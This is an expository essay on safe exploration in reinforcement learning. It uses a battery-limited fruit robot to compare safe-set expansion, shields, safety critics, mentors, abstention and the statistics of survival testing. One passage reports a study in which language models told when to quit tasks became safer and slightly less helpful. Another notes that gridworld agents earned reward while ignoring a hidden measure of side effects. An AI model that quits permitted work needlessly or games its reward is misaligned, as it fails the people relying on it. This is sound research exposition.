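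If every move uses exactly one unit of charge, a robot with a 60-unit battery can go up to 30 squares from the shed and still get back. If each square instead has a 20 per cent chance of being muddy, and crossing mud takes 2 units, a 20-square trip home uses 24 units on average. A robot that kept 24 units in reserve would get home only 63 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent chance it needs 28. These probabilities assume that the squares turn muddy independently. If rain instead soaks the whole orchard on one day in five, the trip takes 40 units on those days, and a reserve of 28 fails one time in five.

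Vignola and colleagues write that methods like this one, designed for environments with a limited number of states, have strong guarantees but don't scale well to continuous problems.

### Growing a safe set from one safe square

An agent can sometimes judge a place from measurements taken nearby, using a statistical model called a *Gaussian process*. Given measurements at a few places, the model provides an estimate for every other place, with a margin of error that widens with distance from the measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, explain that the SafeOpt algorithm first used these margins in bandit problems, to test only options that were safe with high probability. Later work extended the idea to agents that must travel from one state to another.

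Take a row of squares numbered from 0, and let g be the firmness of the ground minus the minimum that will bear the robot. A square is safe if g is at least 0. Before any measurements, the model's estimate of g is 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. The designer also has to make an assumption about smoothness, here that the values of g on squares x and y have a correlation of

exp(−(x − y)²/(2ℓ²)).

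The length scale ℓ sets how gradually the ground changes. With ℓ = 2, the correlation is 0.88 between neighbouring squares and 0.32 between squares three apart. The robot treats a square as safe if the lower bound, which is the estimate minus two standard deviations, is at least 0.

Without measurements, the lower bound is −2 on every square, so the robot can't certify any of them. The designer has to supply a starting safe set, which here is square 0. The robot measures the ground there, with a typical error of 0.1, and gets 2.0. This raises the lower bound for square 1 to 0.79, so square 1 joins the safe set. The algorithm then sends the robot to the square at the edge of the safe set where g is most uncertain. This is square 1, where the robot measures 1.6 and updates the model.

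| Square | Lower bound before this step | New estimate | New standard deviation | New lower bound | Safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 1.41 | Already in |
| 2 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Joins |
| 3 | −1.25 | 0.44 | 0.68 | −0.91 | Not yet |

The robot must measure square 2 before it can move on to square 3. It also needs a safe path to each new square and back. If it can roll down a bank from square 1 to square 2 but can't climb back up, square 2 stays out of the set, even though the ground there is firm. The check can also include battery charge.

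The result depends heavily on ℓ. A hole at square 2 with g = −1 would be far outside the model's range of 0.30 to 1.66, and the robot would drive into it. With a more cautious choice of ℓ = 1, the lower bound for square 1 would be −0.39 after the first measurement, and the robot could never leave square 0, however carefully it measured the ground there. Two standard deviations also give only about 98 per cent confidence for each square separately, so a guarantee that covers all the squares at once needs wider margins.

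Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues replace them with an average of nearby measurements, which takes the same short time to update however many there are. Their smoothness assumption is a number L, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. If a certified square has a lower bound l, then a square at distance x from it is safe when

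l − Lx ≥ h,

where h is the lowest safe value. With h = 0 and L = 0.6, a lower bound of 1.4 certifies squares up to two away. Averaging over neighbours introduces an error that more data can't remove. With their settings for a 20-by-20 grid, the margin of error falls from 0.33 after one measurement to 0.10 after a hundred, but never below 0.08.

The proof guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, provided that L is correct, the starting set is safe, and the agent knows where each move leads. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on expected cost because it covers the whole run. However, the tests used δ = 0.05, which would allow a failure in one run out of 20.

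On the 20-by-20 grid, neither their algorithm nor one based on Gaussian processes entered an unsafe state. On a 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, their algorithm had no violations and the Gaussian-process algorithm had one. That difference is too small to show which is safer, but theirs was clearly faster, taking 0.79 seconds to explore compared with 10.73.

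Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 states on this map, nearly three times as many as the algorithm they compared it with. The map has only 1,600 squares, a sixth of them unsafe, so this can't be a count of different safe squares. They used L = 0.08 for both maps. If they measured distance in squares, they assumed that level ground takes at least seven squares to steepen to 29 degrees, which may not be true near a crater.

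A safe set also can't grow across a gap. If the only way to a good part of the orchard crosses ground the robot can't certify as safe, the robot will never get there, even if that part is safe. Vignola and colleagues describe the same limit for policies, where a better policy may be safe but unreachable because every gradual change towards it passes through unsafe policies.

### Checking each action before the agent takes it

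A *shield* checks each action the agent proposes before the agent takes it. It uses a model to predict whether the action could lead to failure and, if so, substitutes a fallback action known to be safe.

The fruit robot's shield would allow a move only if the remaining charge covered the distance home, and would otherwise send the robot south. When the robot has 11 units of charge and ten squares to go, the shield would raise its chance of getting home at ε = 0.1 from 46 to 100 per cent. If the robot had 25 units on the same square, the shield would allow every move. The shield therefore makes exploration depend on the robot's charge without changing ε.

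Suppose, though, that each move uses 1.1 units when the model assumes 1. Starting with 60 units, the robot can drive 28 squares out before the shield turns it round with 29.2 units left. It needs 30.8 to get home, so it stops two squares from the shed. The error would do no harm if the robot always stayed near the shed, but if it learns that the best fruit is far away, it will go as far as the shield allows on every trip, and at that distance a small error is fatal. Adding a margin to the shield's calculation would prevent this but shorten the robot's range.

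McCarthy and colleagues criticize shields and related methods for relying on strict assumptions, such as prior knowledge of the environment or access to a safe policy, and for sometimes exploring too cautiously. One such method they describe interrupts an action that is about to break a constraint and then resets the environment. This doesn't help an agent that can't be reset.

If the designer has no model of the danger, the agent can learn a *safety critic*, a second value function that estimates the future cost of each action just as Q estimates its future reward. The agent draws an action, checks its estimated cost, and draws again if the cost is too high. McCarthy and colleagues describe a version with deliberately conservative cost estimates.

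Suppose that one action in four is fatal, and that the critic rejects 99 per cent of the fatal actions and none of the safe ones. About one in 300 of the exploratory actions it accepts is then fatal. If ε = 0.1 and the best-looking action is always safe, the critic raises the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 steps from practically zero to 72 per cent, but more than a quarter of agents still die.

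If the agent has never failed, a critic trained only on its experience has no examples of failure and may rate every action as safe. Failures in a simulator, or by other robots, can provide these examples, which are useful to the extent that they resemble the failures the agent will face.

Lin and colleagues train two controllers together, a regular one to do the task well and an emergency one to keep the agent within a set of safe states. The algorithm evaluates each emergency action assuming the regular controller takes the most harmful action it could, so the protection doesn't depend on the regular controller behaving well. They prove that if some emergency policy can always keep the agent in the safe set, the policy their algorithm converges to will do so with probability 1.

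The paper states that this guarantee doesn't cover exploratory training, or a policy that has had only a finite amount of training. The proof also requires the agent to keep trying every combination of regular and emergency actions in every safe state. If any of these combinations can lead out of the safe set, the agent will leave it repeatedly during training. The algorithm starts a new episode each time this happens, so it is suitable for a simulator but not for a robot that would be destroyed by leaving the safe set.

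### Starting from a policy that already works

Designers often have a policy that is safe but mediocre, perhaps from a simulator or from recordings of earlier work. Wendl and colleagues use such a policy as the fallback in an algorithm called SOOPER. The agent may take an exploratory action at step t only if

cost so far + γᵗ × (cautious estimate of the cost from here on) < d.

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the action and then follows the fallback policy. If the total reaches d, the fallback policy chooses the action instead.

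Suppose the limit on total cost is 10 and discounting is negligible. An agent that has incurred no costs so far may try an action with an estimated cost of 8. Once it has incurred a cost of 3, it may no longer try the same action in the same state. The agent therefore has less freedom to explore as it uses up the limit.

To make the estimate cautious, SOOPER learns several models of the environment and measures how much they disagree. It adds a penalty for this disagreement to the cost of every predicted step, so actions with uncertain results have a higher estimated cost until the agent has collected more data about similar situations.

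The agent tries out risky behavior only in simulations based on what it has learned. A simulated run ends whenever the fallback would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would go on to earn. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback wherever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will give it more choices later.

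Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that the agent's regret is sublinear. The proof assumes, among other things, that the fallback is safe under every model the designer considers plausible at the start, and that the true environment is one of these. Because the limit applies to expected cost, it can still permit some deaths. The researchers leave state-specific limits and learning in a single run without resets to future work.

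In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with fallback policies trained under slightly different physics. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five, and on each task it did at least as well as any rival that also stayed within the limit. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the fallback's reward over five repetitions and stayed within the limit throughout. In most of these experiments the cost is an average over 128 runs, so it can be within the limit even if some runs went badly. This is acceptable if the car only bumps a tyre, but not if a bad run could destroy it.

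Vignola and colleagues account for uncertainty differently, with an algorithm called SBSRL that draws several plausible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is at least slightly below the limit in every one. Suppose nine models out of ten predict that a car will pass well clear of a tyre, and the tenth predicts a collision. The car may still clear the tyre in the average of the ten predictions, but SBSRL would reject the policy if the collision made the expected cost too high in the tenth model.

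In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every round of training over five repetitions. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. In three tests on a real race car, SBSRL improved on the initial policy and remained safe. The safety measure was the energy the car lost in hitting a tyre, so the car could try again even after a violation. The average-only version lost more energy this way during training.

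SBSRL has a guarantee similar to SOOPER's, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. It needs a policy that is known to be safe beforehand, and enough models that at least one is close to the truth. If p is the chance that a randomly drawn model is close enough, the number required is

log δ / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, 29 models are enough. But p shrinks exponentially with the number of variables in the state. If one variable gives p = 0.1, four similar variables give 0.0001, and the agent needs about 30,000 models. On the race car, the agent observed 45 numbers, too many for any computer to draw enough models. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer models are enough in practice, and on the car they used an ensemble of neural networks instead. The proof therefore doesn't cover the car's good results, though they are still evidence for the method.

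SBSRL also limits when the agent explores. It requires each policy to visit states with at least a certain total uncertainty, instead of giving a bonus for exploration. If the policy with the highest expected reward already does this, the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, the agent has little left to learn and exploration ends.

### When caution hides the safe route

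Overestimating danger can prevent an agent from finding a safe policy. In McCarthy and colleagues' maze, an existing algorithm that limits how bad the worst 5 per cent of episodes are should have learned to take the long route. It did so in six of its ten training runs when a guard was on the short route in 15 per cent of episodes, and in only three of ten when a guard was there in 10 per cent. It could get stuck taking neither route, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimating the cost of the long one.

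Their alternative, ORAC, keeps several estimates of each action's reward and cost and, while exploring, favours actions with good optimistic estimates. The optimistic cost is the average estimate minus a multiple of the spread. In the maze, ORAC learned the long route in 100 per cent of runs with the more frequent guard and 80 per cent with the less frequent one.

Optimistic estimates of risk are dangerous for an agent that can die. If two critics estimate an action's chance of death at 0.015 and 0.045, the average is 0.03 and the spread is 0.015. McCarthy and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 in the maze, so the optimistic estimate would be the average minus twice the spread, which is zero. The agent would therefore tend to try the actions whose danger is least certain. Keeping within a risk budget requires an upper bound on the danger instead. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC doesn't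 guarantee safe exploration and aims for a policy that is safe after training.

Even after training, ORAC sometimes exceeded its cost limits. In a navigation task with moving obstacles and a cost limit of 10 on the worst half of episodes, ORAC averaged 9.6 and the existing algorithm averaged 11.9. When the limit applied to the worst quarter, both exceeded it, ORAC averaging 12.7 and the existing algorithm 11.4. In a simulation of heating and cooling a building through power cuts, both algorithms stayed under a limit of 720 on the worst 5 per cent of episodes, and ORAC earned more reward.

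### Learning from failures alone

Sometimes the only safety information is whether an episode ended in failure. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents Safe-CRL, a method that makes better use of this information for agents that learn to reach goals by treating the states they reached as examples of goals. The existing version of this approach uses only the states before a failure and does not account for how soon the failure came. A robot that runs to its goal and immediately falls over therefore gets about as much credit as one that arrives and stays upright.

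Li and colleagues correct this with a quantity they call survival mass. If the agent lasts L steps after an action before failing, the survival mass is 1 − γᴸ. With γ = 0.99, the survival mass is 0.10 for 10 steps, 0.87 for 200 and 1 if the agent never fails. A small network learns to predict the average survival mass of each action, and the agent adds the logarithm of this prediction to the action's score. A prediction of 0.10 lowers the score by about 2.3, and a prediction of 0.87 lowers it by 0.14.

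Safe-CRL survived longer on average than the existing version on all 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks. In one task, where a humanoid robot had to avoid large pits, the time it spent at its goal rose from 8 to 474 of a possible 1,000 steps. In a comparison using smaller networks on a task without pits, a humanoid's average survival rose from 114 to 413 steps. Since an episode could last 1,000 steps, more than half of the episodes must still have ended in failure.

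Safe-CRL learns only from failures that happen, so it has no safety guarantee during training and gives an agent no protection from its first real death. It can help a designer make better use of deaths in a simulator.

### Choosing a method

Which method to use depends mainly on what the designer knows before the agent starts. If the designer has none of the knowledge in the table and no simulator to gather it in, they need another source of evidence, such as a human teacher.

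| What the designer has | Method | What the guarantee covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cost signal, and resets | CMDP with an adjustable penalty | Expected cost, after training | The agent exceeds the limit while learning |
| A cost signal, resets, and agents that get stuck through caution | Optimistic exploration (ORAC) | Nothing during training | The agent underestimates uncertain dangers |
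| A signal that an episode ended in failure, and resets | Safe-CRL | Nothing during training | The agent has to fail many times to learn |
| Beliefs about where actions lead | Returnability | The chance of getting back from each plan | The beliefs are wrong, or small risks add up over many trips |
| A safe starting place, the result of each move, and a limit on how fast danger changes | Safe-set expansion | Every state in the run, with high probability | The danger changes more suddenly than assumed |
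| A reliable model of the danger and a fallback action | Shield | Every action, if the model is right | Small errors strand the agent at the edge of what the shield allows |
| Records of earlier failures | Safety critic | Nothing, unless the critic's errors have a known limit | The critic accepts a kind of danger missing from the records |
| A safe but mediocre policy, and a range of plausible models | SOOPER or SBSRL | Expected cost in every episode, with high probability | The true environment is outside the range, or the limit itself permits deaths |

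## When the danger cannot be learned without meeting it

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to none forever, and the agent can't tell them apart beforehand from what it observes. It can only guess, and it can't try again if it guesses wrong. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the only evidence against the fatal action comes from taking it.

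The evidence must therefore come from outside the agent's own trials. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) sort earlier theoretical work by the outside knowledge it assumes. The first two rows of the table below and the mentor come from their list.

| Outside knowledge | What it costs |
|---|---|
| The exact rule that separates safe actions from fatal ones | The designer must already know everything about the danger |
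| A fallback action with a known safety margin, and a maximum harm per step | A small margin permits little exploration |
| A teacher policy that can act in any state | Someone has to write it, and its mistakes become the agent's |
| A mentor who takes over or answers on request | The mentor's time, and the delay before an answer |
| A model that can generate imaginary behavior, and people to judge it | Many judgements, and a model that already predicts the danger |
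| A safe way to do nothing, and a limit on how suddenly rewards change | All the reward the agent passes up |

As an example of the second row, suppose the expected cost must stay below 1 per step, the fallback costs 0.5, and no action can cost more than 10. The agent can then try any action on 5 per cent of steps and stay within the limit. But this calculation requires a maximum cost that the designer can accept, and there is no such maximum for an action that destroys the agent.

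### A teacher for unfamiliar states

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) starts from a controller that does the task safely but badly. Its algorithm, PI-SRL, stores states and the action taken in each. A new state counts as known if it is within a distance θ of a stored one, and as unknown otherwise.

The agent first copies the teacher. Its memory starts empty, so at first every state is unknown and the teacher chooses the action, which the agent stores. In a known state, the agent repeats the action stored for the nearest state in memory. In a car-parking task, the teacher hardly ever had to act after about 50 trials.

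The agent then explores by adding random noise, with standard deviation σ, to the stored action in known states. Whenever this takes it into an unknown state, the teacher acts until the agent returns to a known one. PI-SRL thus does the opposite of novelty rules, which make an agent explore most where it has been least. The agent learns only from runs that score within 5 per cent of its best so far, and it replaces a stored action only if the new one did better than expected.

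García and Fernández tested it in four simulations: parking a car around an obstacle, balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a helicopter in wind, and running a company that goes bankrupt if it loses more than 10 per cent of its net assets. With σ at 0.0009, the car never crashed but parked only slightly better than before. At 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle but crashed in an average of 79 trials out of 500. At 0.9, it crashed more often and earned less reward.

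The helicopter gained more from cautious exploration. At a medium σ, it didn't crash in 5,000 episodes and lost about 36,000 points per episode, compared with 78,000 for the teacher. With ten times as much noise, the loss fell to about 15,000 points, but the helicopter sometimes crashed. In all four tasks, the setting that earned the most also caused failures.

García and Fernández accept that some failures are inevitable once the agent goes beyond what the teacher has shown it. They advise starting with a tiny σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. This doesn't help an agent that can't survive any damage. They also found that the number of failures depends on how far the known states are from the fatal ones. The pole fell about twice as often per trial in the first 4,000 trials as in the next 8,000, because the agent gradually learned to keep the pole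 closer to upright. They leave it to future work to raise σ when failure is far away and lower it when failure is close.

The weak point is that a familiar state isn't necessarily safe. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the car's steering, the car kept crashing even with σ at zero.

The fruit robot shows another way this can happen. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between one state and the next. Each move changes the robot's distance from the shed by one and its charge by one, so θ is √2, or about 1.4. Suppose the teacher once drove home from ten squares away with exactly ten units. The same square with nine units is only 1 away from that state, which is less than θ, so it counts as known. The robot would repeat the teacher's moves and stop one square short of the shed. Calling the teacher wouldn't help, since by then no policy could get the robot home.

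### A mentor who does the exploring

Besides proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. At each step it either takes the action its current beliefs rate highest or lets a mentor choose. It defers to the mentor with probability

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, ηV(m, k)/m), summed over every m ≥ 1 and every k from 0 to m − 1.

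V(m, k) is the information that the agent, k steps ago, could expect to gain from m steps of the mentor's control. Information means the change in the agent's beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. The designer chooses the constant η. The weights add up to 1, so if ηV(m, k)/m were 0.2 for every m and k, the mentor would take over on one step in five. The formula includes stretches of many lengths because some facts can be learned only after several steps in a row. Looking back k steps keeps β from dropping sharply as soon as such a stretch has begun.

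Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor tends to zero and its policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's in the long run. The proofs assume that the agent's initial beliefs give some weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that rewards beyond some fixed horizon hardly matter. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. It therefore can't keep expecting to learn more than some fixed amount from the mentor.

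Like asymptotic optimality, the second guarantee compares policies only from the agent's current state, so Mentee satisfies it even at the bottom of a pit. Cohen and colleagues also point out that only the exploration is safe. Mentee can still walk into a trap while exploiting if it has drawn the wrong conclusion from what it has seen.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, dispensers that usually give 1 point, and traps that deduct 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. A mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, and the other three agents had no access to anyone who knew where the traps were, so the comparison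 mostly measures the value of that knowledge.

This approach depends on the mentor being safe. If the mentor could recognize every dangerous action in advance, Cohen and colleagues would prefer a veto, which interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. They argue for letting the mentor act because people avoid many dangers they couldn't identify, since the long and peculiar sequences of actions that lead to them never come to mind. But the mentor has to be safe for this agent in its present condition. For example, a driver who knew every ditch in the orchard but couldn't see the battery gauge would eventually strand the robot.

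### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut summarizes a related result that he and colleagues proved in 2025. Their agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but when its current state is unlike any it has seen, it asks a mentor to demonstrate the right action. They prove that its regret and its number of questions both grow sublinearly, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question fall towards zero. The proof covers environments with irreversible mistakes and no resets.

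Regret here is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the mentor's. It includes reward lost during learning, so an agent that fell into a pit early would fail this test even though it could pass Mentee's. The guarantee assumes local generalization, meaning that information about one state applies to similar states, but less reliably as the similarity decreases. The agent must also be able to measure that similarity perfectly. Plaut calls this requirement unrealistic and doesn't intend the algorithm for practical use.

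An experiment in the video game CoinRun shows how hard it can be for an agent to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall. They then let the agent call a mentor, who would finish the level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to call.

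Two simple rules worked best, though Plaut describes even their success as moderate. Under one, the agent called the mentor when its preferred action had a low probability. Under the other, it called with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to have asked for help the longer a level went unfinished. Plaut notes that the second rule works only because running to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall had been fatal, the agent would often have called too late.

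The first rule uses much the same signal as Usama and Chang's entropy rule, which makes an agent act at random when no action stands out. When failure can be fatal, the agent should ask for help instead.

### Judging behavior that never happened

People can also give advice before the agent does anything. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST, which needs one model that generates starting states and another that predicts the result of each action. The program uses these models to create imaginary runs and asks a person to assign a reward to each step. A neural network learns to predict the rewards. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training, and it plans using both the predicted rewards and the model of what actions do.

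The program composes four kinds of run:

- runs whose rewards the network is most uncertain about
- runs that the network rates highly, to expose high ratings it has given by mistake
- runs that it rates very badly, to collect examples of danger
- runs that are unlike any so far.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a plane that contained a trap. It started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. Methods that learn from real runs found the goal quickly in training but never learned about the trap, so the agent crashed in most test runs. ReQueST generated imaginary runs through the trap, and with enough answers its crash rate fell to zero. It also stayed on the road better than the other methods in a car-racing game. However, simulated users gave all the answers, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge such runs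 or how many they would be willing to judge.

The model that predicts results also needs training data, and Leike and Reddy suggest using random behavior or safe demonstrations. But random behavior is what the agent needs to avoid, and safe demonstrations may never go near the danger. If the fruit robot's model has no data on ditches, it may predict that the robot drives straight over them, and a person watching that imaginary run will approve of it.

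A person may also fail to see that failure is already unavoidable in a given state. The robot with ten units of charge, eleven squares from the shed, looks fine. The people judging would recognize the problem only when the battery was flat ten steps later, so the agent has to plan at least ten steps ahead to avoid entering such a state.

### Declining to act

An agent that has nobody to ask may still be able to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that already has a policy for familiar situations. In each round it receives an input x, a list of n numbers, and either follows the policy (*commits*) or does nothing (*abstains*). When it abstains, it always earns 0 and learns nothing. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

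Distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing has a positive expected reward at the origin, and that this reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The expected reward of committing on any input therefore can't be lower than −L times the input's distance from the origin.

Some caution is provably necessary. If the inputs are so spread out that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. But caution provably isn't always enough. Suppose there are T rounds and every input is at distance T. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose LT − 1 every time, and the agent can't find out which without risking the loss. If it never commits, it may give up T points. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

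Their algorithm abstains whenever an input is farther than about ln T from the origin. It divides the region inside that radius into small cells and commits in a cell unless

average reward so far + margin for chance + margin for variation within the cell < 0.

The agent therefore keeps trying inside the region until it has good evidence of harm. Its protection comes from the radius, which is about 9.2 when L = 1 and there are 10,000 rounds. A bad trial then loses at most about 9 points on average, out of a possible total of 10,000.

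If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most a constant times

(L + s²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where s measures the random noise in the rewards. The first term is the price of learning inside the region, and the second covers the inputs on which the agent never dares to commit. Both are sublinear, but the first approaches T as n grows, so the result is useful mainly for inputs with few numbers. It also takes a very long time to mean anything. Even with n = 1 and every constant equal to 1, the first term drops below T only after more than 20 million rounds. Before that, the bound allows a loss of a full point per round, although the actual loss may be much smaller. The agent must also know L and s in advance.

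Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough game makes up for any loss in their model, which is why the trusted region grows with T. An agent that can die should often play safer in a longer game, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues' agent did on a small budget.

Plaut and colleagues also tested abstaining in practice by telling 12 language models when they should quit a task. Across 144 tasks involving software tools, safety scores rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness scores fell by only 0.03, both on scales from 0 to 3. They did not compare this with a prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the change.

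### Waiting uses up reserves

A language model doesn't use up reserves by quitting a task, and in Liaw and Plaut's model an agent can abstain for ever without penalty. But an agent that depends on reserves will run out if it abstains for too long. Suppose it uses 0.3 units per round whatever it does, and gains 1 unit each time it commits. If it finds only 20 per cent of inputs familiar enough to commit, its reserves shrink by 0.1 units per round on average, so 30 units last about 300 rounds. It would then starve, even if it had made no bad decisions by the algorithm's standards. To survive in the long run, it has to commit on at least 30 per cent of rounds, even if that means accepting less familiar inputs.

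The same problem arises while an agent waits for help. Plaut notes that people may respond slowly and proposes that the agent do nothing, or follow some fallback policy, until they do. PI-SRL's teacher is a program that acts at once, and Mentee's mentor chooses an action on the very step when the agent defers, so neither method has to deal with a delay. For an agent that must keep enough to get home,

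longest safe wait = (reserves − reserves needed to get home) / reserves used per step of waiting.

Suppose the fruit robot is ten squares from the shed and uses 0.2 units per step while standing still. With 25 units it can wait 75 steps and still reach the shed, but with 11 it can wait only 5.

Suppose water has covered the robot's usual way home, and driving through it has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the robot. The robot has asked its owner for a dry route of the same length. At each step there is a 5 per cent chance that the answer arrives, so the average wait is 20 steps. The table gives the robot's chance of getting home under three policies.

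| Charge | Longest safe wait | Drive through at once | Wait for an answer, however long | Wait as long as is safe, then drive through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 steps | 80% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 30 steps | 80% | 79% | 96% |
| 11 | 5 steps | 80% | 23% | 85% |
| 10 | 0 steps | 80% | 0% | 80% |

Waiting is an excellent fallback when the robot has 25 units of charge but fatal when it has 10, though the water is equally dangerous in both cases. The robot does best to wait while it has charge to spare and then take the risk. An algorithm that treated waiting as safe at every level of charge would keep the robot waiting until its battery was flat.

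The robot can avoid most of this risk by asking sooner. To have a 99 per cent chance of an answer in time, it must be able to wait 90 steps, which takes 18 units of charge. It should therefore ask while it still has at least 28 units if it is ten squares from the shed, or 38 if it is twenty. If standing still used as much charge as moving, it would need 100 units at ten squares, but its battery holds only 60.

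## Testing whether the agent explores safely enough

The calculation of when the fruit robot should ask for help is valid only if answers arrive at a known rate and the battery gauge is accurate. To find out how often the robot actually survives, its designer has to run it many times and keep the right records.

### What to record

A simulator resets the agent after every death, so the final policy's reward doesn't show how many times the agent died while learning it. For an agent with one life, the most useful record is the step at which each learning run first fails. The agent's later behavior depends partly on what it learned by dying, which a real agent couldn't have learned. If many robots share what they learn, the total number of failures also matters, because each failure means losing a robot.

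The designer can use the first failures to draw a survival curve, which shows the share of agents still alive after each number of steps. Counting runs that stop for other reasons as survivors can overstate survival. Suppose 100 robots start and 10 die in the first 500 steps. The designer then ends 40 trials to free the machines, and 10 of the remaining 50 robots die by step 1,000. Counting the 40 as survivors gives a survival rate of 80 per cent. The standard correction, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the survival rates among the robots still running in each period, which gives 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. Li and colleagues list a related problem among the limitations of Safe-CRL, which treats a run cut off by the time limit as one that survived.

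The Safe-CRL results also show why reaching the goal is a poor measure of success. In one task with a simulated ant, Safe-CRL raised the time spent at the goal from 277 to 684 of 1,000 steps. The share of episodes in which the ant reached the goal changed much less, because with the older method the ant often got there and failed soon afterwards.

The third thing to record is how much the agent explores at each level of need and danger, because the overall rate doesn't show whether exploration varies with them. A fruit robot that explores on 5 per cent of its steps might explore at that rate whatever its charge. It might also have charge to spare on four-fifths of its steps, explore on 6.25 per cent of those, and never explore on the rest.

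If the program sets ε, the designer should log ε itself, because counting exploratory actions works badly in rare states. Under the risk budget described earlier, the agent may explore only once in 25,000 steps in the most dangerous states, so the designer can learn very little from a few hundred steps without exploration there. If a shield replaces some of the agent's actions, the designer should also log the actions the agent proposed. Otherwise, an agent that keeps trying to drive into a ditch looks the same in the log as one that has learned to avoid it.

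### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 3/n. With a higher failure rate, the agent would complete all n runs without failing less than one time in twenty. The limit is higher if any run fails.

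| Failures in n runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Runs needed to support a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |

Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single robot doing one run a day would need 82 years to complete them.

An agent that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit the designer wants to verify, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent.

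Testing many agents and keeping whichever passes makes it more likely that an unsafe agent will be accepted. If 20 agents each fail in 1 per cent of runs, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will complete 300 runs without failing. The designer should test the chosen agent again on new runs.

The runs must also match the claim. Three hundred episodes with a finished policy are evidence about that policy. To show that learning is safe, the designer needs 300 separate learning runs, each starting from the beginning. Most published tests have far fewer. Wendl and colleagues report the highest cost recorded at any point in training, which is a strict measure, but they repeated each experiment only five times. Five clean learning runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. (The 3/n rule is too rough for such a small n, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

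In a simulator, the designer can check the risk from exploration alone more quickly. Suppose the agent explores in a certain state with probability 0.01, and the designer wants to show that this adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per step. The agent would need about 30,000 visits to explore there 300 times by itself. The designer can instead save the state, make the agent explore from it 300 times, and follow each attempt until the agent recovers or fails. If it recovers every time, h, the probability that exploring there leads to failure, is at most about 0.01, so the added risk is at most about 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. This doesn't test the danger of the best-looking action, and any error in the simulator affects all 300 attempts.

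### An island, a flask and a bridge

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments, none larger than ten squares by ten. In each one, the agent receives a reward, and a performance measure hidden from the agent scores how well it does what the designer wants. In one environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The hidden measure deducts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, where nobody can push it back. Both learning algorithms tested, A2C and Rainbow, earned high rewards without regard to whether the box could be moved back.

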